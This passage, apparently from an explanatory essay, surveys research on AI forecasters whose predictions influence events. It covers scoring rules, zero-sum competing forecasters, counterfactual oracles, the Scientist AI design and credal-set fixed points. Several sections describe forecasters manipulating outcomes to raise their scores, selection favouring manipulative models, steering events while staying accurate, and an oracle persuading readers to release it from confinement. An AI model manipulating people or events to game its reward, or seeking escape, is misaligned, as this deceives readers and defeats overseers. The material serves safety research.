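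With three possible outcomes, even the exponential approach fails. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any L there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. The possible forecasts form a triangle, which can be treated as a map where the height of each point is its honest score G. Forecasts on the same contour line earn the same score when true. Oesterheld and colleagues take a stretch of contour along which the uphill direction barely changes, and construct a reaction in which moving the report sideways along the contour pushes the true probabilities uphill. The forecaster misreports because the sideways move loses almost no score and the uphill movement raises it. This argument doesn't work with two outcomes, because the map is then a line and has no sideways direction.

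The guaranteed error is small, however. For weak reactions, the proof by Oesterheld and colleagues gives an error of at least about 0.013L, where L is the strength of the reaction and the error is the straight-line distance between the announced and true lists of probabilities. A reaction of strength 0.1 therefore forces an error of only about 0.0013. The theorem rules out a perfect three-outcome rule, but not one that is good enough for most purposes.

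### Errors in simulated cases

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated how wrong a forecaster would be under the quadratic score if reactions were linear. With two outcomes and slopes up to 0.5, the worst-case error equalled their upper limit. At higher slopes the errors shrank again, because the best report is always 0 or 1 and a strong reaction makes such a report nearly true. The forecaster had not become more honest. If the fixed point is 0.6 and the slope is 0.9, she reports that the event is certain, and it then has probability 0.96.

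For five outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reactions. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948. The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.100, and half the runs were below 0.076. Moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of 0.1. The average distance from the best report to the fixed point was larger, at 0.152. Errors tended to be larger when the reaction was stronger (a correlation of 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability (0.41).

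These averages describe random reactions, so they aren't estimates for real audiences. To build each reaction, the researchers drew a separate random list of probabilities for each outcome the forecaster could declare certain. Declaring an outcome certain therefore had no built-in tendency to make it more likely, as with a bank run, or less likely, as with traffic on a road. The simulation does show that errors of several percentage points are common when the audience reacts strongly and the forecaster exploits that reaction fully.

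### Holding the outcome fixed

All of this assumes that the forecaster takes her influence into account when she looks for the best score. A designer can prevent that without changing the scoring rule by having her use the repeated correction described earlier. In each round, she treats the probability that her current forecast would produce as fixed and adjusts the forecast to score better against it. In the example, she moves down from 0.675 and stops only at 0.6.

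In machine learning the device has a name. Training adjusts a model along the gradient, the direction in which small changes raise its score fastest. For the quadratic score in the example, the gradient at p is

4(g(p) − p) + 0.3(4p − 2).

The accuracy term, 4(g(p) − p), pulls the forecast towards the truth, and the influence term, 0.3(4p − 2), comes from the forecast's effect on the event. A stop-gradient on g(p) treats it as constant when calculating the gradient, which removes the influence term. At the honest forecast of 0.6, the accuracy term is zero and the influence term is 0.12, so a model that follows the full gradient moves away from 0.6, while one with a stop-gradient stays there.

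Treutlein and Hudson, who also worked on scoring rules, show that small steps of this kind lead to a nearby fixed point whenever the slope of the reaction there is below 1. Jumping straight to each new probability works only if the slope is also above −1. With the slope of −2, where repeated correction failed earlier, a forecaster who moves only a quarter of the way each time cuts her distance from the fixed point to a quarter of what it was with each step.

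In the bank example, the newspaper's forecast still ends at 0.1 or 0.9 depending on where it starts, but the procedure never compares what the two forecasts would earn. Treutlein and Hudson think this is safer than a forecaster who picks the fixed point that gives her the best score. It is harder to exploit, but if the forecast happens to start at 0.7, the bank still suffers a run, even though nobody intended one. They also say that the safest oracles would predict only what they cannot influence. Someone could also choose the starting point on purpose, which raises the question of who should choose.

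Much ordinary training already works this way. A model announces a probability, the event happens or doesn't, and the software adjusts the model so that its forecast would have scored better on that outcome. The outcome is treated as fixed, so the gradient doesn't include the model's influence on it. But Oesterheld and colleagues note that other common methods do reward that influence. Some reinforcement learning methods try different announcements and make the ones that scored well more frequent, including those that scored well because they made the event predictable.

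A stop-gradient inside the training loop also doesn't protect against selection outside it. Suppose a company trains many versions of a model with different settings and keeps the one with the best total score. Even if each version has learned only to match outcomes, one that happens to push people towards predictable behaviour will score higher and be kept. Oesterheld and colleagues take this concern from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, 2020), whose title refers to learners that change their own data. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) cites the same paper for population-based training, which trains a group of models in parallel and repeatedly replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger.

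Training a model only on historical data doesn't guarantee that it won't try to influence events either. The model can't change the past, so it never gains from trying to during training. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that it may therefore learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs. Hudson also considers the possibility that it learns to aim for a high score, and discovers only after release that it can raise the score by changing events. Both models would behave identically on the historical data.

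Prediction markets also weaken the incentive by dividing the influence among many people. In a model that Treutlein and Hudson analyse, traders announce probabilities at the same time, the public sees only a weighted average, and a proper scoring rule pays each trader. A trader with 1% of the weight has 1% of the influence, so the limit on her error is 1% of what it would be if she forecast alone. In the example with slope 0.3, a hundred equal traders would settle at about 0.6004, whereas a single forecaster would announce 0.675. This assumes that all the traders know the reaction function and that no one trades through many accounts. A trader with a large share of the weight can still distort the average.

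### Adding a second forecaster

The impossibility result for three outcomes applies to rules that use only one forecaster's report and the outcome. Whoever pays her usually doesn't know the reaction function, so he can't tell whether she scored well because she was accurate or because she made the event predictable. A second forecaster who knows the reaction function can supply the missing information.

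Let the first forecaster publish p. The second sees p and gives the payer a forecast that nobody else sees until the event is over. Because that forecast is secret it can't affect the event, so under a proper scoring rule the second forecaster does best to report the true probability, g(p). Now pay the first forecaster her own score minus the second's. Under the quadratic score she expects

−2(p − g(p))²,

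which is zero at every fixed point and negative everywhere else. Announcing 0.675 in the example now loses her 0.0055, and announcing 0.6 loses nothing. The argument works for any strictly proper rule and any number of outcomes. It needs no exponential stakes, since whatever the first forecaster gains by making the event more predictable, the second gains too, and the subtraction removes it.

The newspaper would then have no reason to prefer either 0.9 or 0.1, but people who consult a forecaster before making a decision usually care which outcome they get.

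### Forecasts for each decision

Hudson applies the same subtraction to forecasts that help someone make a decision. If a forecast affects events only through what its reader does, the reader can list her options and ask for the probability of the outcome under each. Each of these forecasts assumes a particular choice, so it can't change the outcome it predicts by influencing what she chooses.

A forecast can still change which option a decision-maker picks. Suppose a regulator wants to save a bank and has two rescue plans. Plan A would save it with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.25. A single forecaster receives the logarithmic score for whichever plan the regulator adopts. If he is honest, she adopts A and his expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If he claims that A would succeed with probability only 0.2, she adopts B. An honest forecast for B then gives him a higher expected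 score, −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict. Nobody can test his lie about A, because she never adopts that plan. Hudson takes these numbers from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that if a decision-maker always adopts the plan that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike gives a single forecaster the right incentives.

Two ways around this result already existed. The regulator can choose a plan at random, giving every plan some chance and weighting the scores accordingly, but then she must sometimes carry out a plan she knows to be terrible. Or she can pay the forecaster in proportion to how much she likes the outcome, but then she has to assign a number to every possible outcome in advance.

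Hudson's solution is to hire two forecasters and pay each one his own score minus the other's, so the payments always add up to zero. For each plan, the regulator considers only the more favourable forecast, and she adopts the plan for which that forecast is best.

Suppose one forecaster is honest and the other says 0.2 for plan A. The regulator still adopts A because of the honest forecast of 0.5. The dishonest forecaster's expected score is −0.92 and his rival's is −0.69, so he loses 0.22. If he instead says 0.6 for plan B, she adopts B, and he loses 0.25 to a rival who said 0.25. If both forecasters say 0.2 for A, she adopts B and both get zero, but either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth about A.

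Hudson's proof generalises these cases. In equilibrium, where neither forecaster can do better by changing only his own report, both have an expected score of zero. If one forecaster has made a bad plan look better than the best plan really is, the regulator adopts a plan that this forecaster is wrong about, and his rival can score above zero by reporting honestly on it. If one forecaster has understated the best plan, his rival can state its true value, get it adopted and score above zero. Neither opportunity can exist in equilibrium, so the regulator adopts the best plan and both forecasts for it are true. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this. He concludes that a training process is very unlikely to produce the right incentives by accident.

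The guarantee is weaker for plans that the regulator rejects. The forecasters gain nothing by lying about these plans, but they also lose nothing by telling small lies. A large lie is risky, because the rival can get the rejected plan adopted and collect the difference. The regulator could make honesty strictly best for every plan by always adopting one on which the forecasters disagree. But then the slightest random difference between their forecasts could lead her to adopt a terrible plan.

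The list of options must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants without saying what he would order. A forecaster who predicts that he won't enjoy his meal can lead him to order something cheap, and so make the forecast come true. A more detailed list removes this influence but may contain thousands of options. Hudson shows that the professor can repeatedly split the list in half, compare the halves and keep the better one, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

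### When competitors know different things

The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probability under every plan. Suppose instead that one knows nothing and says 0.5 for every plan. The regulator averages the two forecasts for each plan, a method that Hudson proves works for two well-informed forecasters if her preferences meet a mild consistency condition. If the informed forecaster is honest, the averages are 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B, so she adopts A and he expects to score no better than his rival. If he says 0.1 for A, its average falls to 0.3 and she adopts B. He then expects a score of −0.56 against his rival's −0.69, an advantage of 0.13. He has steered her towards the plan on which his knowledge gives him a larger advantage, and this has halved the bank's chance of survival.

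Using two copies of one AI model makes their knowledge equal, but it can remove the incentive to be honest. If the model predicts that its copy's report will always match its own, its expected reward is zero whatever it reports. The scheme works only if each copy treats the other's report as fixed when choosing its own.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network with random weights determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose the action that looked best. Hudson let the gradient flow through the forecast's effect on the decision maker's choice, so that ordinary training would reward manipulation.

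The networks trained without a competitor became the most accurate about the action the decision-maker chose, because they steered her towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her results stopped improving. Networks trained against a copy of themselves kept getting more accurate across all eight actions, and her results kept improving too.

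In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Training against an identical copy worked about as well as cutting the gradient through the decision maker's choice. This is consistent with the algebra, since the copy's score cancels every gain from influencing her and leaves only the gain from accuracy. Training against a slightly different version removed the manipulation faster and more completely. Hudson produced the differences with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The results held when he changed the scoring rule, the number of competitors or the way the decision maker combined forecasts.

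The experiments confirm that the incentive works as intended when training can act on it directly. They provide less evidence about unequal knowledge, because dropout adds noise to knowledge the forecasters share, whereas the informed forecaster in the rescue example knew something his rival did not. They also do not show what would happen to a large model trained mostly on historical data. Its developers could add exercises in which its forecasts sway simple artificial decision makers, but it might learn to be honest only in exercises of that kind.

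A competitor gains nothing by making events less predictable to spoil his rival's score, because the loss falls on both equally and cancels. He can still gain through actions other than forecasting. A forecaster who gave an election favourite a lower chance than his rival did could bribe the candidate to withdraw, and he would be paid more for it because his rival's score is subtracted from his own. Zero-sum payment removes the incentive to manipulate people through forecasts, but it increases the incentive to manipulate events in any other way that only one of the competitors knows about.

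## The case for shielding the forecast from its own effects

Better scoring rules and zero-sum payment are meant to keep the forecaster from gaining by influencing the event that determines her score, but they leave her able to influence it. Scoring her only when she has no influence would be more direct. Oesterheld and colleagues themselves say that, ideally, a very capable oracle would not think about how to influence the world at all.

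### Scoring only the unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about the oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent and wants only reward, and at least one of the messages it could write would persuade its readers to release it from confinement, which would bring it the highest possible reward. Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, answers as if nobody would ever read what it wrote. For the bank, one round goes like this:

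1. The newspaper asks how likely a run is by the end of the month, and names the public record that will settle the question.
2. The oracle writes down a number, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, say with a probability of 1 in 100.
4. If the device spares the answer, the newspaper switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then reads and prints the number.
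5. If the device erases the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the end of the month, checks the record and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

Write o for the answer, F for the quantity in question and S for the scoring rule, and let I be 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward is then

R = I × S(F, o).

The oracle is scored only on the erased rounds, where nobody reads its report o, so o cannot affect F. The true probability is therefore the same whatever the oracle reports, as proper scoring rules require. The oracle does best by reporting the probability of a run given that nobody reads the report.

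Suppose depositors treat an erased answer like any other day without a forecast, so that the probability of a run is the baseline of 0.2. Under the quadratic score, the oracle's expected score is 0.01 × 0.68 = 0.0068 for writing 0.2 and 0.01 × (−0.30) = −0.003 for writing 0.9. Writing 0.9 would very probably cause a run whenever the newspaper printed it, but the oracle receives no score in those rounds. It also receives no score when people read a message that would persuade them to release it. The oracle must not be able to tamper with the automatic scorer or the random device. It also must not know in advance which answers the device will erase, because it would have no reason to be accurate when it knew people would read its answer.

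In their second design, people read every answer, but the oracle can choose only from a short list of harmless ones. This prevents persuasive messages, but not self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose the newspaper's oracle may write only "run" or "no run", depositors treat these as forecasts of 1 and 0, and the oracle earns a point for being right. If it writes "run", it will be right with probability 0.946, and if it writes "no run", with probability 0.919. It therefore writes "run", although the probability of a run would have been only 0.2 if it had given no answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this design for questions where giving the answer does not change which answer is best.

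### What the unread answers cost

The counterfactual oracle learns only from erased rounds, in which nobody reads its answer. To collect 1,000 outcomes, the newspaper has to ask roughly 100,000 questions at an erasure rate of 1%, or roughly 10,000 at a rate of 10%. At either rate, it loses the use of 1,000 answers.

The newspaper also can't make up for an erasure by asking again. Suppose it always put the same question to a second oracle and usually printed that oracle's forecast of 0.2. The first oracle would take this into account and forecast about 0.158, the probability of a run once depositors have read 0.2. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid repeating a question after an erasure. They also point out that the automatic system needs a real outcome to check. A hospital that asks whether a treatment will work has to try the treatment even when the device has erased the answer.

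They tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people did see it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. The formula implies that a network that predicted unread profits perfectly would still miss each published profit by 30% of what the company would otherwise have earned, for a root-mean-square error of about 4.4. For the company that would have earned 6, the only prediction that would have come true once published was 10.5.

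*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so people read every real answer. But there are then no real erased rounds against which to check the oracle's model of a world where no one reads its answers.

### What past data leave open

Training the oracle on historical records, which its answers cannot have affected, would be easier still. But, as in the previous section, we cannot use such records to tell a model that reports its beliefs from one that aims for a high score. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing it, and consequence-aware if it considers them. Asked about the bank, a consequence-blind oracle might say 0.2, while a consequence-aware one might look for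 the answer that makes the outcome easiest to predict.

Some researchers see a reason to hope for honest reporting. An oracle that reports honestly and one that maximises its score both have to estimate probabilities, but the second must also work out what to announce, which gains it nothing during training. Erasure training is better evidence because it tests the oracle on questions where its answer would have affected the outcome if the answer had not been erased.

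Asking an oracle about an imaginary world does not by itself make it consequence-blind. A person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman may choose an answer to impress friends in the real world. Similarly, an oracle asked about a world where no one reads its prediction could answer inaccurately so that it is asked easier questions later. Rubi and Johannes therefore want each prediction to be a separate task, so that the oracle gains nothing by influencing later questions. They think training may well produce this by default, but know of no way to guarantee it.

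Fixed points can return when there are several oracles, even if each one works as intended. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but that people will read the other's. The same problem arises in the bank example if two newspapers each have an oracle and depositors react to either forecast as before. The first oracle predicts what follows the second's forecast, and the second predicts what follows the first's. Their forecasts can agree only at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the three self-consistent answers return and the baseline of 0.2 is not one of them.

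To avoid this, both oracles would have to imagine a world in which nobody can build an oracle. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to do that, and its answers might not be very useful in a world that has oracles. Rubi and Johannes also suggest having the oracle imagine a simple substitute that always gives the same answer. If the substitute gave 0.2 for the bank, the oracle would give 0.158. This method has a single solution, but somebody has to choose the substitute.

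### The Scientist AI

Erasure leaves an oracle that may have goals with nothing to gain from manipulation. LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a design called the Scientist AI, which is meant to be an oracle that never acquires goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements and proofs, and *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes the design for non-specialists, but neither reports a finished system.

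The design separates estimating from publishing. The Predictor is a trained model that only estimates probabilities, and the Scaffold is code that calls the Predictor and decides whether to release an answer. The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, which is formed by taking a broad range of causal models of the world, giving the simpler ones more weight, and then reweighting them all by how well they explain a fixed set of data. The data distinguish facts from claims. For example, a web page that says the Earth is flat is entered as a record that somebody made that claim, so it doesn't train the Predictor to repeat it.

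Training must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. This rule covers the training objective, each update and the choice of which version to keep, so a company could not pick whichever version scored best after release. Events after a release may enter the data for a later version, but only as ordinary records.

An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how an accurate forecaster could steer an outcome toward a goal. A number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the probability that it goes up is whatever the forecaster announces, provided she announces something between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate. If she wanted the number to reach 10, she could announce 3/4 whenever it was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above, and nobody who checked her accuracy would find anything wrong.

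To rule this out, they define a condition called consequence invariance. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them must leave the Predictor's answers unchanged. Here, up and down can be swapped, so a Predictor that pushed the number up from 5 would have to push it down equally hard from −5. It therefore could not steer the number to 10 from every starting point. It could still hold the number near 0, because that goal is the same in both directions. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior meets the condition and require the training process to respect it, though they concede that this is hard to verify from a model's behaviour.

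### Observing an answer and setting one

A Predictor that ignored the effects of its own answers would make systematic errors, so the design has it predict those effects. To do this, it must treat a released answer as an intervention.

Suppose half of all banks are weak, and the newspaper has printed a forecast of 0.9 only for weak ones. After that forecast, a weak bank suffers a run with probability 0.9, and a sound bank would suffer one with probability 0.5. A reader who sees 0.9 printed for a bank she knows nothing about should expect a run with probability 0.9, because she can infer that the bank is weak. If someone at the printing works puts 0.9 next to a bank picked at random, the probability is only 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5, because depositors react as before but the number is no longer evidence about the bank.

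A Predictor that confused observing its answer with having that answer set from outside would treat the answer as evidence. While considering whether to say 0.9, it would reason that the banks it gives 0.9 are weak, so 0.9 would look better supported than it was. In causal notation, do(answer = q) means setting the answer to q from outside. In the Scientist AI, adding this to a question may change the Predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past, such as the state of the bank's books. Heitzig notes that the distinction matters only if the Predictor models the process that produces its answers. If someone gives it hypothetical answers instead, observing and intervening are equivalent.

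Fornasiere and colleagues describe training questions in which the Predictor is asked how likely the event would be if it answered q, for various values of q, and is told that its actual answer may differ. They call accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem.

Because the prior and the data are fixed before any release, each of these questions has one correct answer under the posterior. For the bank, an ideal Predictor would give 0.2 if the newspaper prints nothing, 0.246 if it prints 0.3, and 0.9 if it prints 0.9. These answers don't depend on what the newspaper eventually does. A question that leaves the release open also has one answer, which averages over the releases the Predictor considers likely. The Predictor therefore never has to choose among fixed points.

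### What the Scaffold may release

The choice returns when the Scaffold has to publish a number. Bengio and colleagues require that the number survive its own release. If y is the event, x the known circumstances and Q the Predictor's estimate, a released value q must satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

This is again the definition of a fixed point, with the Predictor's estimate in place of the reaction function. For the bank, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all pass, and the Scaffold has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If no value passes, the Scaffold may release nothing, or it may release the value with the smallest error. For the road where a jam has probability 0.8 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise, that value is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.3.

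A capable model might still acquire goals by accident, even if training never rewards them. Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm would take a long series of mistakes about safety that fit together, and that very few of the possible Predictors with a given overall error would make exactly those mistakes. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, so the Predictor has to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes them all.

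They present this number only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on assuming independence. A Predictor that had learned one false general rule, such as that flattery is harmless, could misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. Their theorem, which does not assume independence, limits the probability of a dangerous Predictor to the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of error before training, and the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. They argue that both are small, but concede that neither can be computed directly in practice.

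They also consider the objection that a model's answers may not reflect what it internally represents. The Predictor has to support its estimates with explicit statements and assign those statements consistent probabilities, which makes hidden reasoning harder. They claim only a partial solution, because a model may represent things it cannot put into words.

### A false premise

Heitzig objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. Anyone who has read the answer knows that this premise is false, and if the outcome depends on what she now believes, the answer describes a situation she is not in. He adds that she was never in that situation, because she knew when she asked that she would read the answer. This last claim is slightly too strong if the device erases answers at random, since she could not be sure that she would get to read it. But once she reads the answer, she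 knows that it was not erased.

The objection applies to anyone who publishes the no-answer probability as a forecast of what will happen. The table shows how far off such a forecast would be in several of the examples so far. The objection does not apply to the Predictor's answers about particular releases, which are conditional on people reading them.

| Example | If nobody reads a forecast | After publishing that figure | Self-consistent forecasts |
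|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 0.2 | 0.158 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Election with bandwagon voters | 45% | 42.5% | 40% |
| Company profit | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Price of wheat | $4 | $7 | $6 |

The objection is correct for the bank, but the error is small. A depositor who took 0.2 at face value would overestimate the danger by about four percentage points, and with any other baseline the error would be at most 8.1 points. By contrast, a wheat grower who took $4 at face value would be off by $3 a bushel.

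The newspaper cannot correct the error by asking a follow-up question and printing the reply. If it asked what would happen after it printed 0.2, the oracle's answer would be 0.158, which would also be wrong once printed. If the newspaper kept asking, it would again be searching for a fixed point, which the counterfactual question was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What the unread answer is good for

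The counterfactual answer is still accurate about the case it describes, in which the newspaper stays silent and the bank has a run with probability 0.2. An editor deciding whether to print anything needs that number. The Scientist AI uses it the same way. Its guardrail, a safety check within the Scaffold, withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm too far above their level under silence. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) Compared with silence at 0.2, printing 0.9 raises the log-odds of a run by 3.58 and printing 0.6 raises them by 1.79, while printing 0.1 lowers them. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would allow only 0.1. If the baseline were 0.8, printing 0.9 would add only 0.81, so the guardrail would allow it too. Bengio and colleagues note that such a guardrail makes sense only where silence is the cautious option.

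Sometimes the reader wants the forecast to fail. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* gives the example of asking an oracle to identify future risks, where the best result is that people read the warning and prevent the harm. Similarly, a government that asks how many people an epidemic will infect if it does nothing needs a number that excludes the effects of its response, because it wants to know what it has to prevent.

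The premise also does little harm when the reader can barely affect the outcome. One depositor with modest savings who reads the forecast in private hardly changes the chance of a run, so the no-answer probability is nearly right for her. A short forecast horizon also limits the harm. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites Covid-19 forecasters who looked only a short time ahead so that new public health measures would hardly affect the numbers they predicted.

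For readers with more influence, Boeken and colleagues replace the false premise with one the reader can make true. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above 0.5, and that distancing always prevents them. As with the extreme jump earlier, no single forecast can be right. But the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. Climate scientists do this when they give a separate temperature projection for each emissions scenario.

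Making a forecast conditional shields it from its own effects if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition it names, and if nothing else influences both the condition and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that weaker requirements are not enough in general. If we know only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome.

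A forecast about a bank can affect whether it fails by changing how many depositors withdraw their money. A forecast conditional on withdrawals could give the probability that the bank fails if a third of its depositors take their money out. This would help a regulator deciding how much to lend the bank. It wouldn't help a depositor who wants to know how many others will withdraw, because the forecast takes that number as given.

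## The case for answering with a set of probabilities

A depositor who needs a forecast that accounts for its effect on readers again faces the three self-consistent numbers from the bank example. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of picking one of these numbers, using a rule that leaves it no choice about what to report.

### Influence without choice

Heitzig accepts that the oracle influences the event, since people consult it for that influence. He worries about its agency, meaning its freedom to choose one answer when several would come true.

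His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the company raises. Suppose that 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced, though 0.8 would be unstable, like 0.6 for the bank. Nothing in the founder's question favours one of the three, so an oracle that gives a single number is choosing her company's chance of success. If training had biased the oracle towards predictable outcomes, that bias could determine which number it gives.

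A forecaster that must report a single probability has to choose one of these numbers, even if it has no preference among them. If it can report a credal set instead, which is a set of probabilities, it doesn't have to choose. The set might be two numbers, an interval or any other collection of numbers from 0 to 1.

Heitzig applies the reaction function to sets so that he can define when such an answer is correct. If the oracle answers C, the event has probability f(C). When the set has one member, f({p}) equals g(p), and when it is empty, f(∅) equals the baseline a. He assumes that the oracle has an estimate of f(C) for every set it might announce, which is far more than a forecaster needs if she publishes only single numbers.

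The bank's formula covers only single numbers, so it has to be extended to sets. Suppose the depositors are cautious and react to the highest number the newspaper prints, so that f(C) = g(max C). If the newspaper prints {0.1, 0.3}, they behave as if it had printed 0.3, and a run has probability 0.246. The baseline is still 0.2.

### Why the obvious condition fails

The obvious way to extend self-consistency to sets is to require that announcing C leads to a probability that belongs to C, or in symbols

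f(C) ∈ C.

Call this weak self-consistency. Heitzig rejects it for three reasons.

One problem is that the condition doesn't single out an answer. Many sets meet it, and there isn't always a smallest one, which would be the natural choice because a smaller set gives the reader more information. For the bank, {0.1} and {0.9} both meet the condition, and a smallest set would have to lie inside both. Only the empty set does, and it fails the condition because it has no members. The newspaper would still have to choose between 0.1 and 0.9.

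The condition also doesn't account for readers who take only part of the answer seriously. If the newspaper prints {0.2, 0.9}, cautious depositors react to the 0.9 and a run has probability 0.9, which is in the set. But suppose they all dismiss the 0.9 and treat the forecast as 0.2. A run then has probability 0.158, which is not in the set, so the forecast is wrong even though the depositors used a number from it.

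Finally, an oracle could always meet the condition by answering with the whole interval [0, 1], which contains every probability and so gives no information about how likely the event is.

### Strong self-consistency

Heitzig therefore considers every way in which readers could narrow the answer down. For any set C, let

F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

which is the set of probabilities that result when readers adopt some subset C′ of C and act as if that had been the answer. C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C.

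The equation places two conditions on C. First, every way of narrowing C must lead to a probability in C, so readers can't make the answer wrong by adopting part of it. The set {0.2, 0.9} fails this condition. Second, every number in C must result from some way of narrowing it, so the oracle can't widen the answer with probabilities that could never occur. The interval [0, 1] fails the second condition because no announcement raises the probability of a run above 0.946.

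The empty set is a subset of every set, so the baseline always enters the calculation. It can be pictured as a reader who ignores the answer. The subsets of {0.1} are ∅ and {0.1}, which lead to 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, so F({0.1}) = {0.1, 0.2}. The forecast 0.1 is therefore self-consistent as a number but not strongly self-consistent as a set, and the same is true of 0.6 and 0.9. A single number p is strongly self-consistent as a set only if the baseline is also p.

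The definition relies on two questionable assumptions about readers. The first is that a founder who hears {0.1, 0.9} and settles on 0.9 will act just like one who was told 0.9, although she may well be less confident. The second is that everyone narrows the answer in the same way. If half the depositors settle on 0.1 and the other half on 0.9, the probability of a run might be near 0.5, which isn't in {0.1, 0.9}, and F doesn't cover this case. Reporting a whole interval would cover many such mixtures.

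### Lattices and the Knaster–Tarski theorem

There can be several strongly self-consistent sets, just as there can be several self-consistent numbers, but one of the sets always lies inside all the others. This follows from a theorem about ordered systems.

Unlike two different numbers, which can always be ranked by size, two different sets can't always be ranked by inclusion, because neither may contain the other. For example, {0.1} lies inside {0.1, 0.9}, but neither {0.1} nor {0.9} lies inside the other. Any collection of subsets of [0, 1] does have a smallest set that contains them all, their union, and a largest set that lies inside them all, their intersection. An ordered system is called a complete lattice if every collection of its elements has both of these bounds. The subsets of [0, 1] therefore form a complete lattice, with ∅ at the bottom and [0, 1] at the top.

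A map from a lattice to itself is isotone if it preserves the order, so that C₁ ⊆ C₂ implies F(C₁) ⊆ F(C₂). Heitzig's F is isotone because every subset of C₁ is also a subset of C₂, so every reaction that counts for C₁ counts for C₂. This is true however people behave, whether the reaction f rises, falls or jumps.

F is also the smallest isotone map whose value at C always contains the reaction f(C). Let H be any such map. If C′ lies inside C, then f(C′) is in H(C′), which lies inside H(C). So H(C) contains the reaction to every subset of C, which is all of F(C). Someone who wanted only the smallest such map, and didn't care about readers narrowing the answer, would therefore arrive at the same F.

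Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that every order-preserving map on a complete lattice has a fixed point. He also proved that the fixed points form a complete lattice, so there is a least one and a greatest one. He and Bronisław Knaster had shown in 1927 that a fixed point exists when the elements are sets, which is why the theorem is named after both of them.

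The relevant part has a short proof. A set C is sealed if F(C) ⊆ C, meaning that no way of narrowing C leads outside it. At least one sealed set exists, since [0, 1] is sealed. Let L be the intersection of all sealed sets.

1. Take any sealed set C. L lies inside C, and F is isotone, so F(L) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. So F(L) lies inside every sealed set, and therefore inside their intersection, L.
2. Applying F to both sides of F(L) ⊆ L gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L). So F(L) is itself sealed. L lies inside every sealed set, so L ⊆ F(L).
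3. Together these give F(L) = L. Any other fixed point is also sealed, so it contains L.

L is the least set answer, written C⊥. It is the smallest strongly self-consistent set, and Heitzig would have the oracle report it.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem requires an order-preserving map rather than the continuous one Brouwer's theorem requires, and F preserves order by construction. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem, which economists who work with sets often use, does not fit f because it concerns maps from points to sets, while f maps sets to points.

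Anne Davis proved the converse of Tarski's theorem in a note published directly after his paper. She showed that a lattice is complete if every isotone map on it has a fixed point. A designer who limits the answers an oracle may give therefore has to check that the permitted answers still form a complete lattice, or the guarantee of a fixed point may be lost. The finite sets alone do not form one, because the union of infinitely many finite sets can be infinite.

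### What the least set answer contains

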